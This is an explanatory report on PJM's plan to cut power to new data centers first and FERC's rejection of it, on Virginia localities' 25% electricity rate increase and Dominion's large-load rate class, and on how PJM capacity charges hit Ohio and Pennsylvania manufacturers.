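Most of the plants that PJM hopes to buy through the backstop procurement would open after the shortage begins. For the years in between, PJM wanted new data centers without their own power supply to cut their use before any other customer had to. PJM called this idea "connect and manage" until its board renamed it the Interim Resource Adequacy Service on July 27, 2026. PJM filed the plan with FERC on August 13. FERC rejected most of it on October 9 but accepted a definition of large loads and a registry to track them.

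### Which customers would have gone first

The plan applied to customers with a peak demand of at least 50 megawatts that started operating after June 1, 2027 (PJM, 2026). Fifty megawatts is roughly what 25,000 to 50,000 homes use. Most customers of that size are data centers, though a very large factory would also have counted. PJM would have combined the demand of affiliated sites within a mile of each other, so a developer could not avoid the rule by building two 30-megawatt data centers side by side. Customers of utilities that supply their own capacity outside the auctions were exempt.

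A data center could avoid the cuts through an option called "bring your own new capacity." Its owner would have to contract for newly built capacity at least equal to the data center's peak demand, for at least ten years. Capacity assigned to the data center from the backstop would also count. Existing plants would not, because selling their output to a different buyer adds nothing to the grid. By July 2026, 38 data center companies had already promised what PJM was asking for by joining the White House pledge to "build, bring, or buy" the power they need.

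The new capacity would have counted only after it won a commitment in a capacity auction. Because gas plants take so long to build, many data centers opening in 2027 or 2028 could have had their power cut at first. PJM would also have fixed the data center's credit at the plant's rating in the first year of the arrangement. A 150-megawatt gas turbine counts as about 100 accredited megawatts at the 2028/2029 rating and about 88 a year later, but the data center would still have had credit for 100. The region's other customers would have borne that loss, whereas plant owners bear it in the backstop.

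PJM described the plan as a way to connect data centers without waiting for new power plants. Existing rules already allow that, and Conboy noted in the board's July letter that the plan did not deal with connection to the grid. The plan would have let data centers connect sooner only than under stricter proposals, such as the market monitor's requested limit on new connections.

PJM could have ordered cuts only in a delivery year when new large loads without their own capacity left the region short of its requirement. Its operators would also have had to expect too little supply to maintain reserves or keep the grid stable. According to PJM's fact sheet *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* (2026), PJM would first have told utilities to prepare and then ordered the reduction. The cuts would have come before paid demand response and long before rotating outages.

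PJM would have told each utility how many megawatts to cut, and the utility and its regulators would have chosen which customers to cut. Data centers could have reduced their use or switched to backup generators. They might also have been paid for verified reductions, up to a maximum rate approved by FERC. The states would have decided whether to pay them and which customers should cover the cost.

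### A 300-megawatt data center on a cold morning

Suppose a 300-megawatt data center opens in late 2027 with 100 megawatts of new supply accredited under PJM's rules. According to Power Magazine, only the demand not covered by such supply could be cut, which would be 200 megawatts in this case. Suppose also that other new data centers served by the same utility have 800 uncovered megawatts in total, and that the whole region has 5,000.

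If several gas plants fail on a January morning and PJM expects to be 3,000 megawatts short of the power it needs to maintain its reserves, it alerts the utilities and then orders a 3,000-megawatt cut. PJM divides the cut in proportion to each area's uncovered new demand, a method Data Center Frontier describes in *PJM’s New Data Center Power Equation*. A utility whose area has a fifth of that demand must cut 600 megawatts.

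If the state's plan spreads the cut evenly, each data center gives up 60% of its uncovered demand. The 300-megawatt data center, which has 200 megawatts uncovered, then has to cut its grid use by 120 megawatts and can keep using 180. If the state tells the biggest data centers to cut first, this one could have to give up all 200. The other 100 megawatts would not be cut at this stage, but rotating outages could affect them if the shortage got much worse.

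The region could plausibly have had about 5,000 megawatts of uncovered data center demand by summer 2028. PJM forecasts that peak demand will grow by slightly more than that between the summers of 2027 and 2028, and expects nearly all of its growth this decade to come from data centers. If few of them brought their own supply, the cuts could have been about as large as the average shortage in PJM's reserve model. Actual shortages in 2028 would probably be larger, but the plan could still have spared other customers many outages. It would have done much less in the summer of 2027 because it exempted every data center running by June 1 of that year.

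### Whether a data center can cut its use

A data center's owner can reduce the power it draws from the grid by slowing the computers, moving work to another site or turning on generators. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo et al., 2025) describes a field trial of the first approach in Phoenix, Arizona. Software from the startup Emerald AI controlled a cluster of 256 AI chips in a commercial data center, slowing or delaying jobs that could wait and protecting urgent ones. It reduced the cluster's power use by 25% for three hours during peak demand on the local grid, and the jobs still met their performance targets.

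Three hours is close to the average in PJM's model, in which shortages last about three and a half hours on the days they occur. But the cut was too small for the example above. A 25% reduction at a 300-megawatt data center is 75 megawatts, and the utility needs 120. The owner would have to get the other 45 megawatts from batteries, generators or a bigger slowdown.

The Phoenix cluster was also tiny, probably using a few hundred kilowatts, or around a thousandth of what the data center in the example uses. Emerald AI has a commercial interest in the result. The cut depended on having enough work that could wait, and a company that trains AI models can pause for a few hours more easily than one whose computers are answering customers' questions. The trial is good evidence that some AI computing can be flexible, but it doesn't show that every large data center could cut its power use by 40%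 or more on a winter morning.

Backup generators would make deep cuts possible without stopping the computers. Most burn diesel. At a typical 70 gallons per megawatt-hour, replacing 120 megawatts for three and a half hours would take about 30,000 gallons. That is tolerable once or twice a year at one site, but where data centers stand close together, many generators would start at once and people nearby would breathe the exhaust. During a cold spell lasting several days, data centers would also need fuel deliveries on icy roads.

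PJM's current emergency procedures use backup generators only at the third and most serious alert level, shortly before voltage reductions and outages. The new service would have allowed data centers to start theirs at the first level. PJM would have called on data centers before using the demand response it had already paid for, so the generators would have run more often than the rare shortages in PJM's model suggest.

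### An idea that PJM had already dropped once

PJM first proposed cutting power to data centers before other customers in August 2025, under the name "non-capacity-backed load." If PJM expected too little supply, it would ask for volunteers among new customers above 50 megawatts. Volunteers would lose power first in a shortage and, in return, would not pay for capacity (Ohio Manufacturers' Association, *PJM Proposes Non-Capacity Backed Load Arrangements for New Large Loads*, 2025). If too few volunteered, PJM would require others to take part (PJM, 2025).

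Many of PJM's members objected to the compulsory part of the plan. The utility company Exelon argued that national reliability standards did not allow "routine load shedding of a designated customer class as a substitute for resource adequacy," according to Energy Central's *PJM Interconnection's "Non-Capacity-Backed Load" (NCBL) Plan Panned*. A response in PJM's *Critical Issue Fast Path* (2025), a collection of members' comments, called the aims broadly appropriate but the mechanism "misguided."

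In September 2025 PJM proposed letting utilities and power suppliers choose which customers would lose power. The cuts were still compulsory in this version, and PJM dropped it that autumn. PJM's board revived the idea in January 2026. It told staff to design a system that would cut power to new demand that lacked its own generation before PJM used demand response. Exelon's *Develop Process to Provide Large Load Customers Flexibility to Connect* (2026) cites that instruction.

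| | September 2025 proposal | August 2026 filing |
|---|---|---|
| Who would choose the customers | Utilities and power suppliers | Utilities, with state or local regulators |
| What those customers would get | No capacity charges | Possible payment for verified cuts |
| How a new data center could avoid cuts | Bring its own generation or join demand response | Contract for new capacity, or receive a share of the backstop |
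| Place in the emergency steps | Before paid demand response | Before paid demand response |

When the members voted a second time, on June 30, 2026, none of the 11 proposals for the service won two-thirds support. According to Advanced Energy United, PJM had moved during the debate from compulsory cuts toward a registry that states and utilities could use to set up their own programs. The board's July plan nonetheless required utilities to carry out the cuts.

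The registry was much more popular. In a July poll, 54 of 66 respondents agreed that large loads should have to register so that data centers could bear the cost of the capacity they need. Supporters included utilities, plant owners and large customers.

### Why FERC rejected it

FERC found that the plan intruded on the states' authority and might also be discriminatory, Howland reported. Data centers usually buy their power at retail. The Federal Power Act leaves retail sales "to the states alone," the commissioners wrote in the order, as quoted in SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026).

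PJM had tried to stay within federal authority by giving utilities only a total number of megawatts to cut. But its proposed rule required them to make the cuts "among the Eligible New Large Loads." Under that wording, a state could have chosen which new data centers to cut, but it could not have treated data centers like other customers. This weakens PJM's claim that it left the choice of customers to the states.

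FERC's language about retail sales echoes *FERC v. Electric Power Supply Association*, a 2016 Supreme Court decision that upheld FERC's rules on demand response payments in wholesale markets. Demand response programs also change how much power retail customers use, but customers join them voluntarily, whereas PJM's service would have applied to a new data center whether or not its owner agreed.

Whether the plan is unlawfully discriminatory is harder to decide. The law forbids only undue discrimination, so FERC can allow different treatment if differences between the customers justify it. PJM argued that new large loads are a separate class because they cause the shortage and can avoid the cuts by bringing new supply. Households and existing businesses can't reasonably build a power plant to protect themselves from shortages caused by other customers' growth.

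However, a megawatt used by an old data center contributes as much to a shortage as a megawatt used by a new one. A data center that opened in May 2027 would have kept full service, while an identical one that opened in July would have lost power first. Avoiding the cuts by bringing new supply would also have been slow, since data center companies have to wait for gas turbines too. PJM had a better reason to distinguish between customers with and without new capacity than between those that opened before and after June 1.

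PJM pointed out that FERC had already accepted a similar service in the Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in part of the central United States. That service lets large customers connect if the operator can interrupt their power until enough power plants and transmission lines are ready. The main difference seems to be that customers there accept interruptions in exchange for an earlier connection. FERC's October order therefore doesn't rule out interruptible service for data centers in general.

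FERC kept only "two small pieces" of PJM's plan, the definition of a large load and the registry, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Strike Two* (2026). PJM had made this easier by telling FERC that parts of the plan could stand on their own.

FERC also rejected PJM's plan to exclude new large loads without their own power supply from its demand curve. Forecast data center demand therefore stayed in the December 2026 auction, which consumer advocates later asked FERC to delay.

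### What PJM can still do

PJM's definition of a large load is broader than the one FERC had suggested. In June, FERC (2026) told PJM that its rules appeared unjust because they did not define a large load. FERC proposed a threshold of 50 megawatts, but only for new customers that connect at more than 69 kilovolts and do not share a site with a power plant. PJM's registry covers both new and existing customers, at any voltage, including those that share a site with a power plant.

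Power suppliers must report their large customers to the registry, and PJM can ask utilities for missing information. The entries include each customer's location, its backup generators and their fuel, and the opening date of each phase. PJM can use the entries to improve its forecast and divide the cost of the backstop. It can also share them with states that want to set up their own programs for cutting power to data centers first. In August, PJM mentioned plans for workshops involving Virginia's utility regulator and the Data Center Coalition, an industry group.

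State programs would avoid the legal problem, but a shortage can spread across several states. If one state cuts power to its data centers and the next does not, the first state's data centers could go without power to protect customers in the second, including data centers there. Advanced Energy United wrote that many advocates also wanted a single regional test for new capacity because states might give different amounts of credit for the same kind of plant.

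PJM can also offer data centers voluntary interruptible service. In August, it promised FERC a separate filing on transmission service for large customers "willing and able" to limit their use of the grid. Howland reported that PJM proposed its one-year joint study of large loads and power plants in November, while other grid operators put more emphasis on flexible demand and rules for customers who bring their own capacity. A voluntary service would reduce the capacity PJM needs only if data centers sign up, and they have little reason to give up full service unless they can connect sooner or pay less.

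## Virginia: data center growth and a county that asked staff and schools to save power

On June 26, 2026, Henrico County manager John Vithoulkas emailed thousands of county employees, including teachers and first responders, asking them to use less electricity. The Virginia county, just outside Richmond, has more than 350,000 residents and a cluster of data centers. At the time, PJM was still working out how to cut power to data centers in a shortage. Henrico made the request to save money, although some news coverage tied it to strain on the grid.

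### What Henrico asked for

Vithoulkas (2026) told employees in *Message from the County Manager* that the electricity rate for all county and school buildings would rise by 25% on July 1. The increase would add an estimated $5 million to costs in the next fiscal year, and the county expected more increases. Vithoulkas asked employees to turn off lights and computers when they left work, adjust blinds against the sun, unplug chargers and appliances, and avoid space heaters. The email set no savings target and did not mention data centers.

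If a 25% increase costs the county $5 million a year, it had been paying about $20 million. To keep its bill at that level, the county would have to use 20% less electricity, which is a lot to expect from what Vithoulkas called "slight adjustments." The county estimates that a space heater costs $150 to $300 a year to run. Even at $300 each, employees would have to give up at least 16,700 heaters to offset the increase.

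The county was already short of money, and each department was looking for ways to cut expenses by 3%. Henrico Citizen (2026) reported that the schools had budgeted $14.6 million for electricity, 17% more than the year before. If they used as much power as the previous budget assumed and paid 25% more for it, they would need about $1 million more than the $14.6 million.

If the county had meant to relieve the grid, it would have asked people to cut back during the hours of highest demand. Turning off computers overnight saves money, but the grid usually has spare power then, and giving up space heaters doesn't reduce demand in July. The county's communications director described the email as good fiscal and environmental stewardship.

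Some news coverage described the request differently. *Virginia county tells schools, businesses to 'conserve electricity'* (Hale, 2026) linked it to data center demand on the grid, but the email went to county employees and contained no request to businesses. *Virginia county urges power saving measures amid 25% electricity rate hike* (McGreevy, 2026) described the voluntary steps as strict cutbacks ordered by the manager. *County With 37 Data Centers Asks Schools to ‘Conserve Electricity’* (Gault, 2026) quoted the email at length and correctly gave its purpose as saving money, but also said that data centers raise the cost of power for everyone who lives nearby.

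The number of data centers in Henrico has little to do with the electricity rate its government pays. Local governments across Dominion's territory faced the same average increase, including those without data centers. Sources differ on how many data centers the county has. Gault counted 37, while Henrico Citizen counted at least 16 in the county's eastern corridor, where the developer QTS plans up to 17 more.

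### How local governments buy power

Henrico buys electricity through the Virginia Energy Purchasing Governmental Association (VEPGA), which negotiates multi-year contracts with Dominion for about 170 counties, cities, towns, school systems and public authorities. Virginia's utility regulator, the State Corporation Commission, sets Dominion's rates for households and most businesses, but VEPGA members pay the rates in their contract.

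The contract that began in July 2026 took months to negotiate. VEPGA warned members in February of an increase of up to 32%, and the Virginia Association of Counties (VACo) passed on a similar warning that spring in *Dominion Energy Rates for Localities to Increase by Up to 30 Percent* (2026). Members learned the final average, 24.9%, in mid-June, about two weeks before it took effect. VACo explained that each member's increase depends on its mix of rate schedules. Streetlight rates rose by more than the average.

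In *July 1, 2026-June 30, 2028 VEPGA Contract Overview*, VEPGA's chair and vice-chair, Burr and Lord (2026), explained the increase. The table shows how much more members will pay Dominion each year.

| | From July 1, 2026 | Further increase from July 1, 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Base rates | $42 million | $12 million, for purchased capacity |
| Fuel | $92 million | At least $54 million, postponed from the first year |
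| Average rate increase | About 25% | At least 12% |

Fuel accounts for about 69% of the first-year increase. Burr and Lord attributed the higher fuel costs to natural gas prices, which rose more than expected in 2025, jumped during a very cold January 2026 and rose again because of the war with Iran. Dominion passes on fuel costs without a profit, so VEPGA could negotiate when its members would pay them but not how much they would pay.

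The memo mentions data centers mainly to explain the cost of capacity. Burr and Lord wrote that demand had outgrown supply throughout PJM, especially in Dominion's zone, and that data centers were the main but not the only cause. The contract's separate $12 million charge for capacity starts in July 2027, so it did not contribute to the increase that prompted Vithoulkas's email. The $42 million rise in base rates may also include some capacity costs.

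The second increase will leave rates 37% to 40% above their June 2026 level, depending on whether VEPGA measured the 12% from the old rates or the new ones. VACo called 12% "likely optimistic" because it doesn't account for any further rise in fuel costs. The figure also excludes a charge that Virginia plans to introduce in 2027, when the state rejoins a regional carbon trading program.

Household rates change on a different schedule. The Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Final Order* (2025) raised a typical household's monthly bill by $11.24, or 7.5%, in January 2026 and by another $2.36 in January 2027. Dominion had asked for increases of $14.73 and $4.84. These figures exclude fuel, so they can't be compared directly with the 25%.

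Dominion has also proposed spreading about $1.2 billion in unpaid fuel costs for these customers over seven to ten years, with interest. VEPGA members will pay theirs within two years, without interest, which is partly why local governments face a sharper increase now. Burke Connection's *Virginia School Divisions, Municipalities Face 25% Electric Bill Spike* pointed out that their residents may still pay some of that increase through local taxes.

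### Demand in Dominion's zone

Dominion's zone has more data centers than any other part of PJM. Data centers bought about a quarter of the electricity that Dominion sold in Virginia in 2024. In autumn 2025, Dominion told investors that it had about 47 gigawatts of data center projects at various stages of contracting, most without a final service agreement. If all of these projects were built and drew 70% of that capacity, the rate PJM assumes in most zones, they would use about 33 gigawatts, a fifth of the forecast peak for the whole PJM region in 2028.

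Few people expect all of those projects to go ahead. PJM still expects most of the region's growth to come from four areas, including Dominion's zone. Because the zone can't import enough power in some emergencies, serving more data centers there will take new local power plants, new transmission lines or both.

State regulators were more cautious than Dominion about how quickly data centers would arrive. When they set rates for 2026 and 2027, they allowed for data center spending only if customers had signed service agreements or had signed or pending construction authorizations. PJM accepted all the data center demand in Dominion's forecast as firm. An underestimate by the state would be easier to correct than one by PJM, because Dominion can recover reasonable extra spending later, while a low PJM forecast could leave the region short of power plants for years.

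After the July 2026 auction fell short, Dominion pointed to fossil-fuel plant closures and other limits on the system as well as data centers, according to *Power grid auction falls short of meeting 2028-29 energy needs* (Shaw, 2026). Dominion earns money by building plants and lines for data centers, so it has an interest in attributing the shortage to other causes too. But PJM also cites plant closures in explaining the shortage.

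### A separate rate class for the largest customers

The State Corporation Commission's order of November 25, 2025, created a rate class, GS-5, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers customers with a demand of at least 25 megawatts at one site and a load factor of at least 75%. Load factor is a customer's average use divided by its peak use, and data centers have a high one because they run day and night.

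Dominion has to build lines, substations and power plants before a data center opens. GS-5 uses minimum charges and long contracts to reduce the risk that other customers pay for equipment a data center turns out not to need. For a new data center that contracts for 100 megawatts, the main terms would be:

- The owner pays for at least 85 megawatts of transmission and distribution service and 60 megawatts of generation, even if the data center uses only 40.
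- The contract lasts 14 years, which can include up to four years of building up to full use.
- An owner who leaves early pays the minimum charges for the remaining years.
- The owner posts $150 million in collateral, or as little as $45 million with strong credit, and gets back a fourteenth of it each year.

With three years' notice, the owner can give up 20 megawatts for free and another 30 if a different customer takes them over. New customers must pay the minimum generation charge even if they buy their power from a competing supplier, because Dominion has to be ready to serve them if they come back.

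The protection has several gaps. The 14-year contract and the collateral apply only to customers who sign a service agreement and start service in 2027 or later, which gives developers a reason to sign before the end of 2026. Customers that Dominion served before 2016 don't have to pay the minimum charges. A gas plant can run for decades, so a data center that closes after 14 years could leave other customers paying for a plant built to serve it. The minimum generation charge also excludes the cost of PJM capacity, so if a data center uses less power than planned, its owner doesn't have to pay a minimum share of the capacity that Dominion bought to meet the expected demand.

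The commission also postponed the larger question of how to divide the cost of power plants among all customers. Dominion must present at least three alternatives to its current method in its 2027 rate case, which will set rates from January 2028. Clean Virginia, an advocacy group that took part in the case, criticized the delay in *State Corporation Commission Approves Dominion Rate Hike, Punts on Data Center Costs* (2025).

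Dominion's own figures suggest that its largest customers have been paying too little relative to what it costs to serve them. In 2024 the company earned a 6.28% return on the equipment it used to serve the customers who will move to GS-5, and just 3.01% on the transmission part. Only outdoor lighting brought in a lower return. The return on the large customers who will stay in the next class down, GS-4, was more than 20%. These results depend on the same method of dividing costs that the commission wants to change, so they don't show the exact size of any subsidy, but the gap is wide enough to justify the review.

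### Who pays for PJM capacity

In early 2026, Virginia legislators tried to settle who should pay for capacity. The first version of the Virginia General Assembly's *H 1393* (2026) to pass would have required Dominion to propose charging all its net PJM capacity costs to customers in the GS-5 rate class. Large factories and warehouses with at least 200 workers could have opted out of the class. Regulators could still have rejected the proposal.

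In *Response to Senator Lucas Letter* (2026), staff at the Virginia State Corporation Commission estimated the effects for 2027. Their figures also include the cost of financing local equipment for new large customers before it goes into service.

| Customers | Estimated change in 2027 |
|---|---|
| Typical household | $5.52 less per month |
| Businesses in classes GS-1 to GS-4 | 2.9% to 3.7% less |
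| GS-5 customers | 15.8% more |
| Local governments and agencies | $19.1 million less per year |
| State government accounts | $8.3 million less per year |

For households, $5.52 is about 40% of the $13.60 a month that the commission's order adds over two years. Local governments would have gained proportionally less, since their $19.1 million is only about 14% of the $134 million first-year increase in the VEPGA contract. If Henrico's share of the savings matched its share of the increase, it would have saved roughly $700,000 of its extra $5 million. Even if data centers had paid for all of Dominion's PJM capacity, most of Henrico's increase would have remained. The estimate excludes any effect of data centers on fuel costs, which can rise when gas plants run more often.

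Charging data centers for all the capacity would also have made them pay for more than the costs they cause. Dominion would need some of that capacity even without them, to meet household demand on cold mornings or to replace plants it has closed. The market monitor put data centers' share of the region's capacity cost at 38% for the July 2026 auction. Their share in Dominion's zone is probably higher, but not 100%.

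Governor Abigail Spanberger proposed amendments that removed this part of the bill, and legislators accepted them. Spanberger then signed the legislation, Inside Climate News reported. Regulators had already rejected similar requests, according to the Salem Times-Register. The amended law requires regulators to take "all steps necessary" to keep households from paying generation and distribution costs for data centers. The new wording covers more kinds of cost than the original but lets regulators decide what data centers owe, so households and local governments can't count on the savings in the staff's estimate.

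In a separate case in July 2026, Spanberger's administration and consumer advocates asked regulators to make data centers pay for high-voltage transmission lines that serve only them, according to news reports collected by the Governor of Virginia. The cost of lines that also serve other customers is harder to divide, because those lines can make the grid more reliable for everyone.

### What data centers pay in taxes

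Virginia's counties and cities tax data center buildings and the computers inside them. Companies replace the computers every few years, which keeps the taxable value high. The Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission, the state legislature's research agency, reported in December 2024 that data centers provided from less than 1% to 31% of local revenue in the five places where the industry was most established.

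In 2024, Henrico put $60 million of data center tax revenue into a trust fund for affordable housing, 12 times the $5 million increase in the county's annual electricity costs. Although the deposit was made once and the higher electric rates will continue, data centers have probably brought Henrico's government much more revenue than they have added to its electricity costs.

To attract the industry, Virginia exempts qualifying data centers from sales tax on computers and other equipment, which saved companies about $928 million in fiscal year 2023, according to the same agency. The savings have probably grown since, because companies have been buying more equipment. The state budget that took effect in July 2026 added a tax on the energy data centers use, which the governor described as the first of its kind. The tax raises money for the state but does not lower Dominion's rates.

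Local tax revenue from data centers stays in the counties and cities that have them, while Dominion spreads its costs across its whole territory. A school system in a county without data centers faces the same average 25% increase as Henrico's, with no data center taxes to help pay for it.

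## Rust Belt manufacturers and their capacity charges

Fuel caused most of the increase in Henrico County's electricity costs, but for many factories in Ohio and Pennsylvania, capacity charges have grown fastest. Reuters' *Big Tech data centers are driving up power bills* (2026) reports that electricity costs at the Belden Brick Company in Sugarcreek, Ohio, rose 90% in 2025. The company's monthly capacity charge rose from $1,600 to $12,000, according to Inside Retail's *How are data centers driving up manufacturers' power costs*. Plaskolite, which makes plastic products, paid $1.2 million for a year of capacity at its Pennsylvania and Ohio plants, up from $200,000 the year before.

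Belden's capacity charge grew 7.5-fold and Plaskolite's grew sixfold, while the auction price in most of the region grew more than ninefold between 2024/2025 and 2025/2026. PJM's new accreditation method probably explains part of the difference, because it lowered the number of accredited megawatts each customer has to buy.

Capacity charges may account for only about half of the 90% increase in Belden's bill. Manufacturers and energy experts told Reuters that capacity can make up as much as 30% of a factory's bill, compared with about 10% for a household. If Belden's $12,000 capacity charge is 30% of its monthly bill, the bill is about $40,000, up from $21,000, and capacity added $10,400 of the $19,000 increase. The rest would have come from other charges, such as energy and transmission.

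Industrial customers have also seen bigger percentage increases than households. In the year to December 2025, average industrial electricity prices rose 31% in Pennsylvania and 26% in Ohio, compared with 7% nationwide, Reuters calculated from Energy Department data. Residential prices rose 14% in Pennsylvania and 9% in Ohio. Factories pay less than households per kilowatt-hour, mainly because they use less of the local distribution network, so the same increase in wholesale costs raises their price by a larger percentage.

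### How a few summer hours set the charge

A factory pays for energy according to how many megawatt-hours it uses and when. Transmission and distribution charges cover the high-voltage and local lines, and for large customers they usually depend on some measure of peak demand. The capacity charge depends on how much power the factory used in a few hours of the previous summer.

After each summer, PJM identifies the five days with the highest demand across the region and the peak hour on each. In most zones, the utility averages the factory's use in those five hours. That average determines the factory's charge for the twelve months starting the following June:

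*capacity charge = average use in the five hours × local growth factor × forecast pool requirement × price × 365*

A factory that averaged 10.4 megawatts in those hours has an obligation of 10 megawatts under the factors in Dynegy's worksheet (1.0254 for growth and 0.938 for the pool requirement). The table shows the cost of 10 megawatts at the price in most of the region.

| Delivery year | Auction held | Price ($ per megawatt-day) | Yearly cost of 10 MW |
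|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/2025 | December 2022 | 28.92 | $106,000 |
| 2025/2026 | July 2024 | 269.92 | $985,000 |
| 2026/2027 | July 2025 | 329.17 | $1.20 million |
| 2027/2028 | December 2025 | 333.44 | $1.22 million |
| 2028/2029 | July 2026 | 325.00 | $1.19 million |

Bills in 2026 therefore reflect the auctions of July 2024 and July 2025. This factory pays about $1.11 million for the year, at $269.92 per megawatt-day for the first five months and $329.17 for the remaining seven. The July 2026 auction price won't affect bills until June 2028, when it will lower the charge slightly.

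Electricity use in the summer of 2026 will affect bills sooner. In early July, extreme heat pushed demand on PJM's grid to a record, and PJM asked some customers to cut back, according to Inside Retail. If those hours remain among the summer's five highest for demand, a factory that kept running will pay higher capacity charges from June 2027 through May 2028 than if it had cut back.

### Why a plant that never stops has little room to save

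At the 2026/2027 price, each megawatt a factory avoids using in all five hours saves it about $116,000 the following year. Nobody knows in advance which hours will count, so a manager might cut production for three hours on 15 hot afternoons to catch all five. Even then, the factory saves about $2,600 for each megawatt-hour it gives up, 22 times the average wholesale cost of power in the first seven months of 2026.

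A factory whose only shift ends at 3 p.m. may already owe very little in capacity charges, because PJM's summer demand usually peaks in the late afternoon or early evening. Tosoh SMD, which makes materials for electronics in Grove City, Ohio, is considering more production on the night shift, when electricity is cheaper. That would also move some of its electricity use away from the peak hours, but the company finds the shift hard to staff.

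A plant that runs around the clock has fewer options. A large kiln or furnace can take days to heat up, and stopping it for an afternoon can ruin what is inside. The plant's use in the five peak hours will be close to its average for the year, whatever the price. But it spreads the charge over more production. At a constant 10.4 megawatts, the factory in the example pays about $13 in capacity charges per megawatt-hour in 2026/2027, up from a little over $1 in 2024/2025. A factory that uses the same amount at the peak but runs only 4,000 hours a year pays about $29 in 2026/2027.

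Some manufacturers are considering generating their own power. Belden may install generators, and Plaskolite is considering running on a direct supply of natural gas. A generator that runs in all five peak hours reduces the capacity charge as much as stopping the machines would. But if a 5-megawatt generator breaks down in one of those hours, the factory's average grid demand across the five hours rises by a megawatt, which adds about $116,000 to the charge.

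FERC may also make on-site generation less attractive. Very large customers in PJM that have their own generators pay transmission charges only on power they draw from the grid. FERC has proposed charging them for the power they generate too, because they rely on the grid when their generators fail. Manufacturers' groups have asked for exemptions.

Factories can also earn money from capacity by joining demand response. If a plant can cut its use by 5 megawatts when PJM calls, that cut is worth about $415,000 in 2026/2027, when PJM rates demand response at 69%, and about $560,000 in 2027/2028, when the rating is 92%. The company that signs up the plant keeps part of the money, and there are penalties for failing to deliver. PJM measures the commitment against the plant's peak use, so a megawatt that the plant already avoids using at the peak can't also earn a demand response payment. Like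 avoiding the peak hours, demand response is difficult for a plant that can't stop in the middle of a process.

Belden has raised its brick prices by 4%, but its profits have still shrunk. Other manufacturers told Reuters that they might slow their growth or relocate. Some manufacturers can't expand even if they are willing to pay. CUNY's *As data centers reshape US energy markets* (2026) cites a December 2025 survey of food and beverage manufacturers in which 52% of those that wanted to expand said their utility didn't have enough capacity for them. The article also points out that data centers are good customers for makers of steel, cooling equipment and electrical products, so higher power costs are only part of their effect on manufacturing.

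### Who avoids the auction price

Two neighboring factories can pay very different amounts for the same electricity use. Unless its contract lets the supplier pass on price changes, a factory that signed a multi-year, fixed-price contract before July 2024 may keep paying the old price for capacity until the contract ends, and then face the whole increase at once.

Factories served by utilities that supply their own capacity pay regulated rates, which depend mostly on the cost of the utility's plants and contracts. Factories in AEP Ohio's territory don't have that protection because AEP Ohio, a subsidiary of American Electric Power, owns no power plants. Its customers buy from competing suppliers or pay a default rate that AEP Ohio sets through supplier auctions.

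In August 2026 the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO) tried to protect large customers on that default rate. Data centers on that rate must now notify AEP Ohio before they increase their demand, according to The Times Leader's *PUCO takes steps to limit data center power cost increase* (2026). AEP Ohio then buys their power separately and charges them the full cost. This keeps a sudden jump in data center demand from raising the default rate for factories, but it can't change PJM's capacity price, which data centers and factories both pay.

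### AEP Ohio's data center tariff

AEP Ohio had already stopped accepting new data centers in central Ohio because its transmission lines could not carry enough power there. PUCO approved special terms for data centers on July 9, 2025, and ordered the company to start connecting them again. The terms apply to new data centers, and expansions of existing ones, of at least 25 megawatts. AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* lists the main ones:

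- The owner pays for up to 85% of the contracted capacity, even if the data center uses much less. For 200 megawatts, the minimum is 170.
- The contract lasts eight years, plus up to four years of building up to full use.
- An owner can leave early only after the fifth year at full use, and must pay three more years of minimum charges.
- The owner posts collateral worth half of all the minimum charges, unless it has strong credit and plenty of cash.
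- The owner must control the site and pay $10,000 to $100,000 for a study before AEP Ohio will offer a contract.

The minimum was 65% under AEP Ohio's earlier terms, according to the law firm Vorys. Because AEP Ohio doesn't own power plants, the tariff protects other customers from paying for unused lines and substations but not from higher capacity prices. It therefore would not have prevented Belden's increase.

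*Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs* (Tomich, 2026) reported that about 50 customers had asked AEP Ohio for a total of 30,000 megawatts before the tariff. (AEP gave PJM a figure of 38,000 in September 2025.) The study fee cut the total to 13,023 megawatts at 36 sites, and by February 2026 developers had signed contracts for 5,642, less than a fifth of the original 30,000.

A fee of $100,000 is tiny next to the cost of a large data center, so developers who gave up 17,000 megawatts at that stage probably lacked a site or a customer, or had found a better location. AEP Ohio later acknowledged that the 30,000 megawatts were "purely speculative," according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Speculative Forecasts Drive Real Costs as Grid Expansion Accelerates*.

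The later drop, from 13,023 to 5,642, is harder to interpret. In a letter, AEP Ohio (2025) told applicants that none of their projects could get power before about the end of 2031, when it expected a new transmission line from Indiana to be ready. Some projects in central Ohio would have to wait until at least 2033. Developers had 60 days to sign. A company with a real project might well have refused and looked for power in another state, possibly still within PJM.

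The tariff also did not apply to a larger group of projects, the 12,219 megawatts of data centers that AEP Ohio had under contract before the new terms took effect, according to Evans in *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working*. Later contracts bring the total to almost 17,900 megawatts by 2035, while AEP Ohio's peak demand has recently been between 8,000 and 10,500 megawatts. The older contracts matter more for the 2028/2029 shortage because those data centers can open sooner and their owners never had to pass the stricter test.

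Some of this growth already shows in electricity demand. *My keynote address for the Ohio Manufacturers' Association* (Koomey, 2026) compares demand in four Ohio utility areas since 2019 and finds significant growth only in AEP Ohio's. Requests have also picked up again. *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending* (Howland, 2026) reports that the parent company's contracted large loads across all its states had risen 22% to 84 gigawatts by October 2026, mainly because of one 10.4-gigawatt data center in Ohio. That project is almost twice as large as everything developers had signed for under the tariff by February.

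### What manufacturers want

The Ohio Manufacturers' Association mainly blames the utilities' demand forecasts. Its president, Ryan Augsburger, told WYSU that PJM "counts uncertain future demand as though it's guaranteed" (*Ohioans to continue to see high electric bills based on latest auction*, 2026). The group wants state regulators to investigate the forecasts. *Ohio manufacturers say utilities inflating demand forecasts* (Tomich, 2026) describes a legislative proposal that would require utilities to get regulators' approval for their forecasts.

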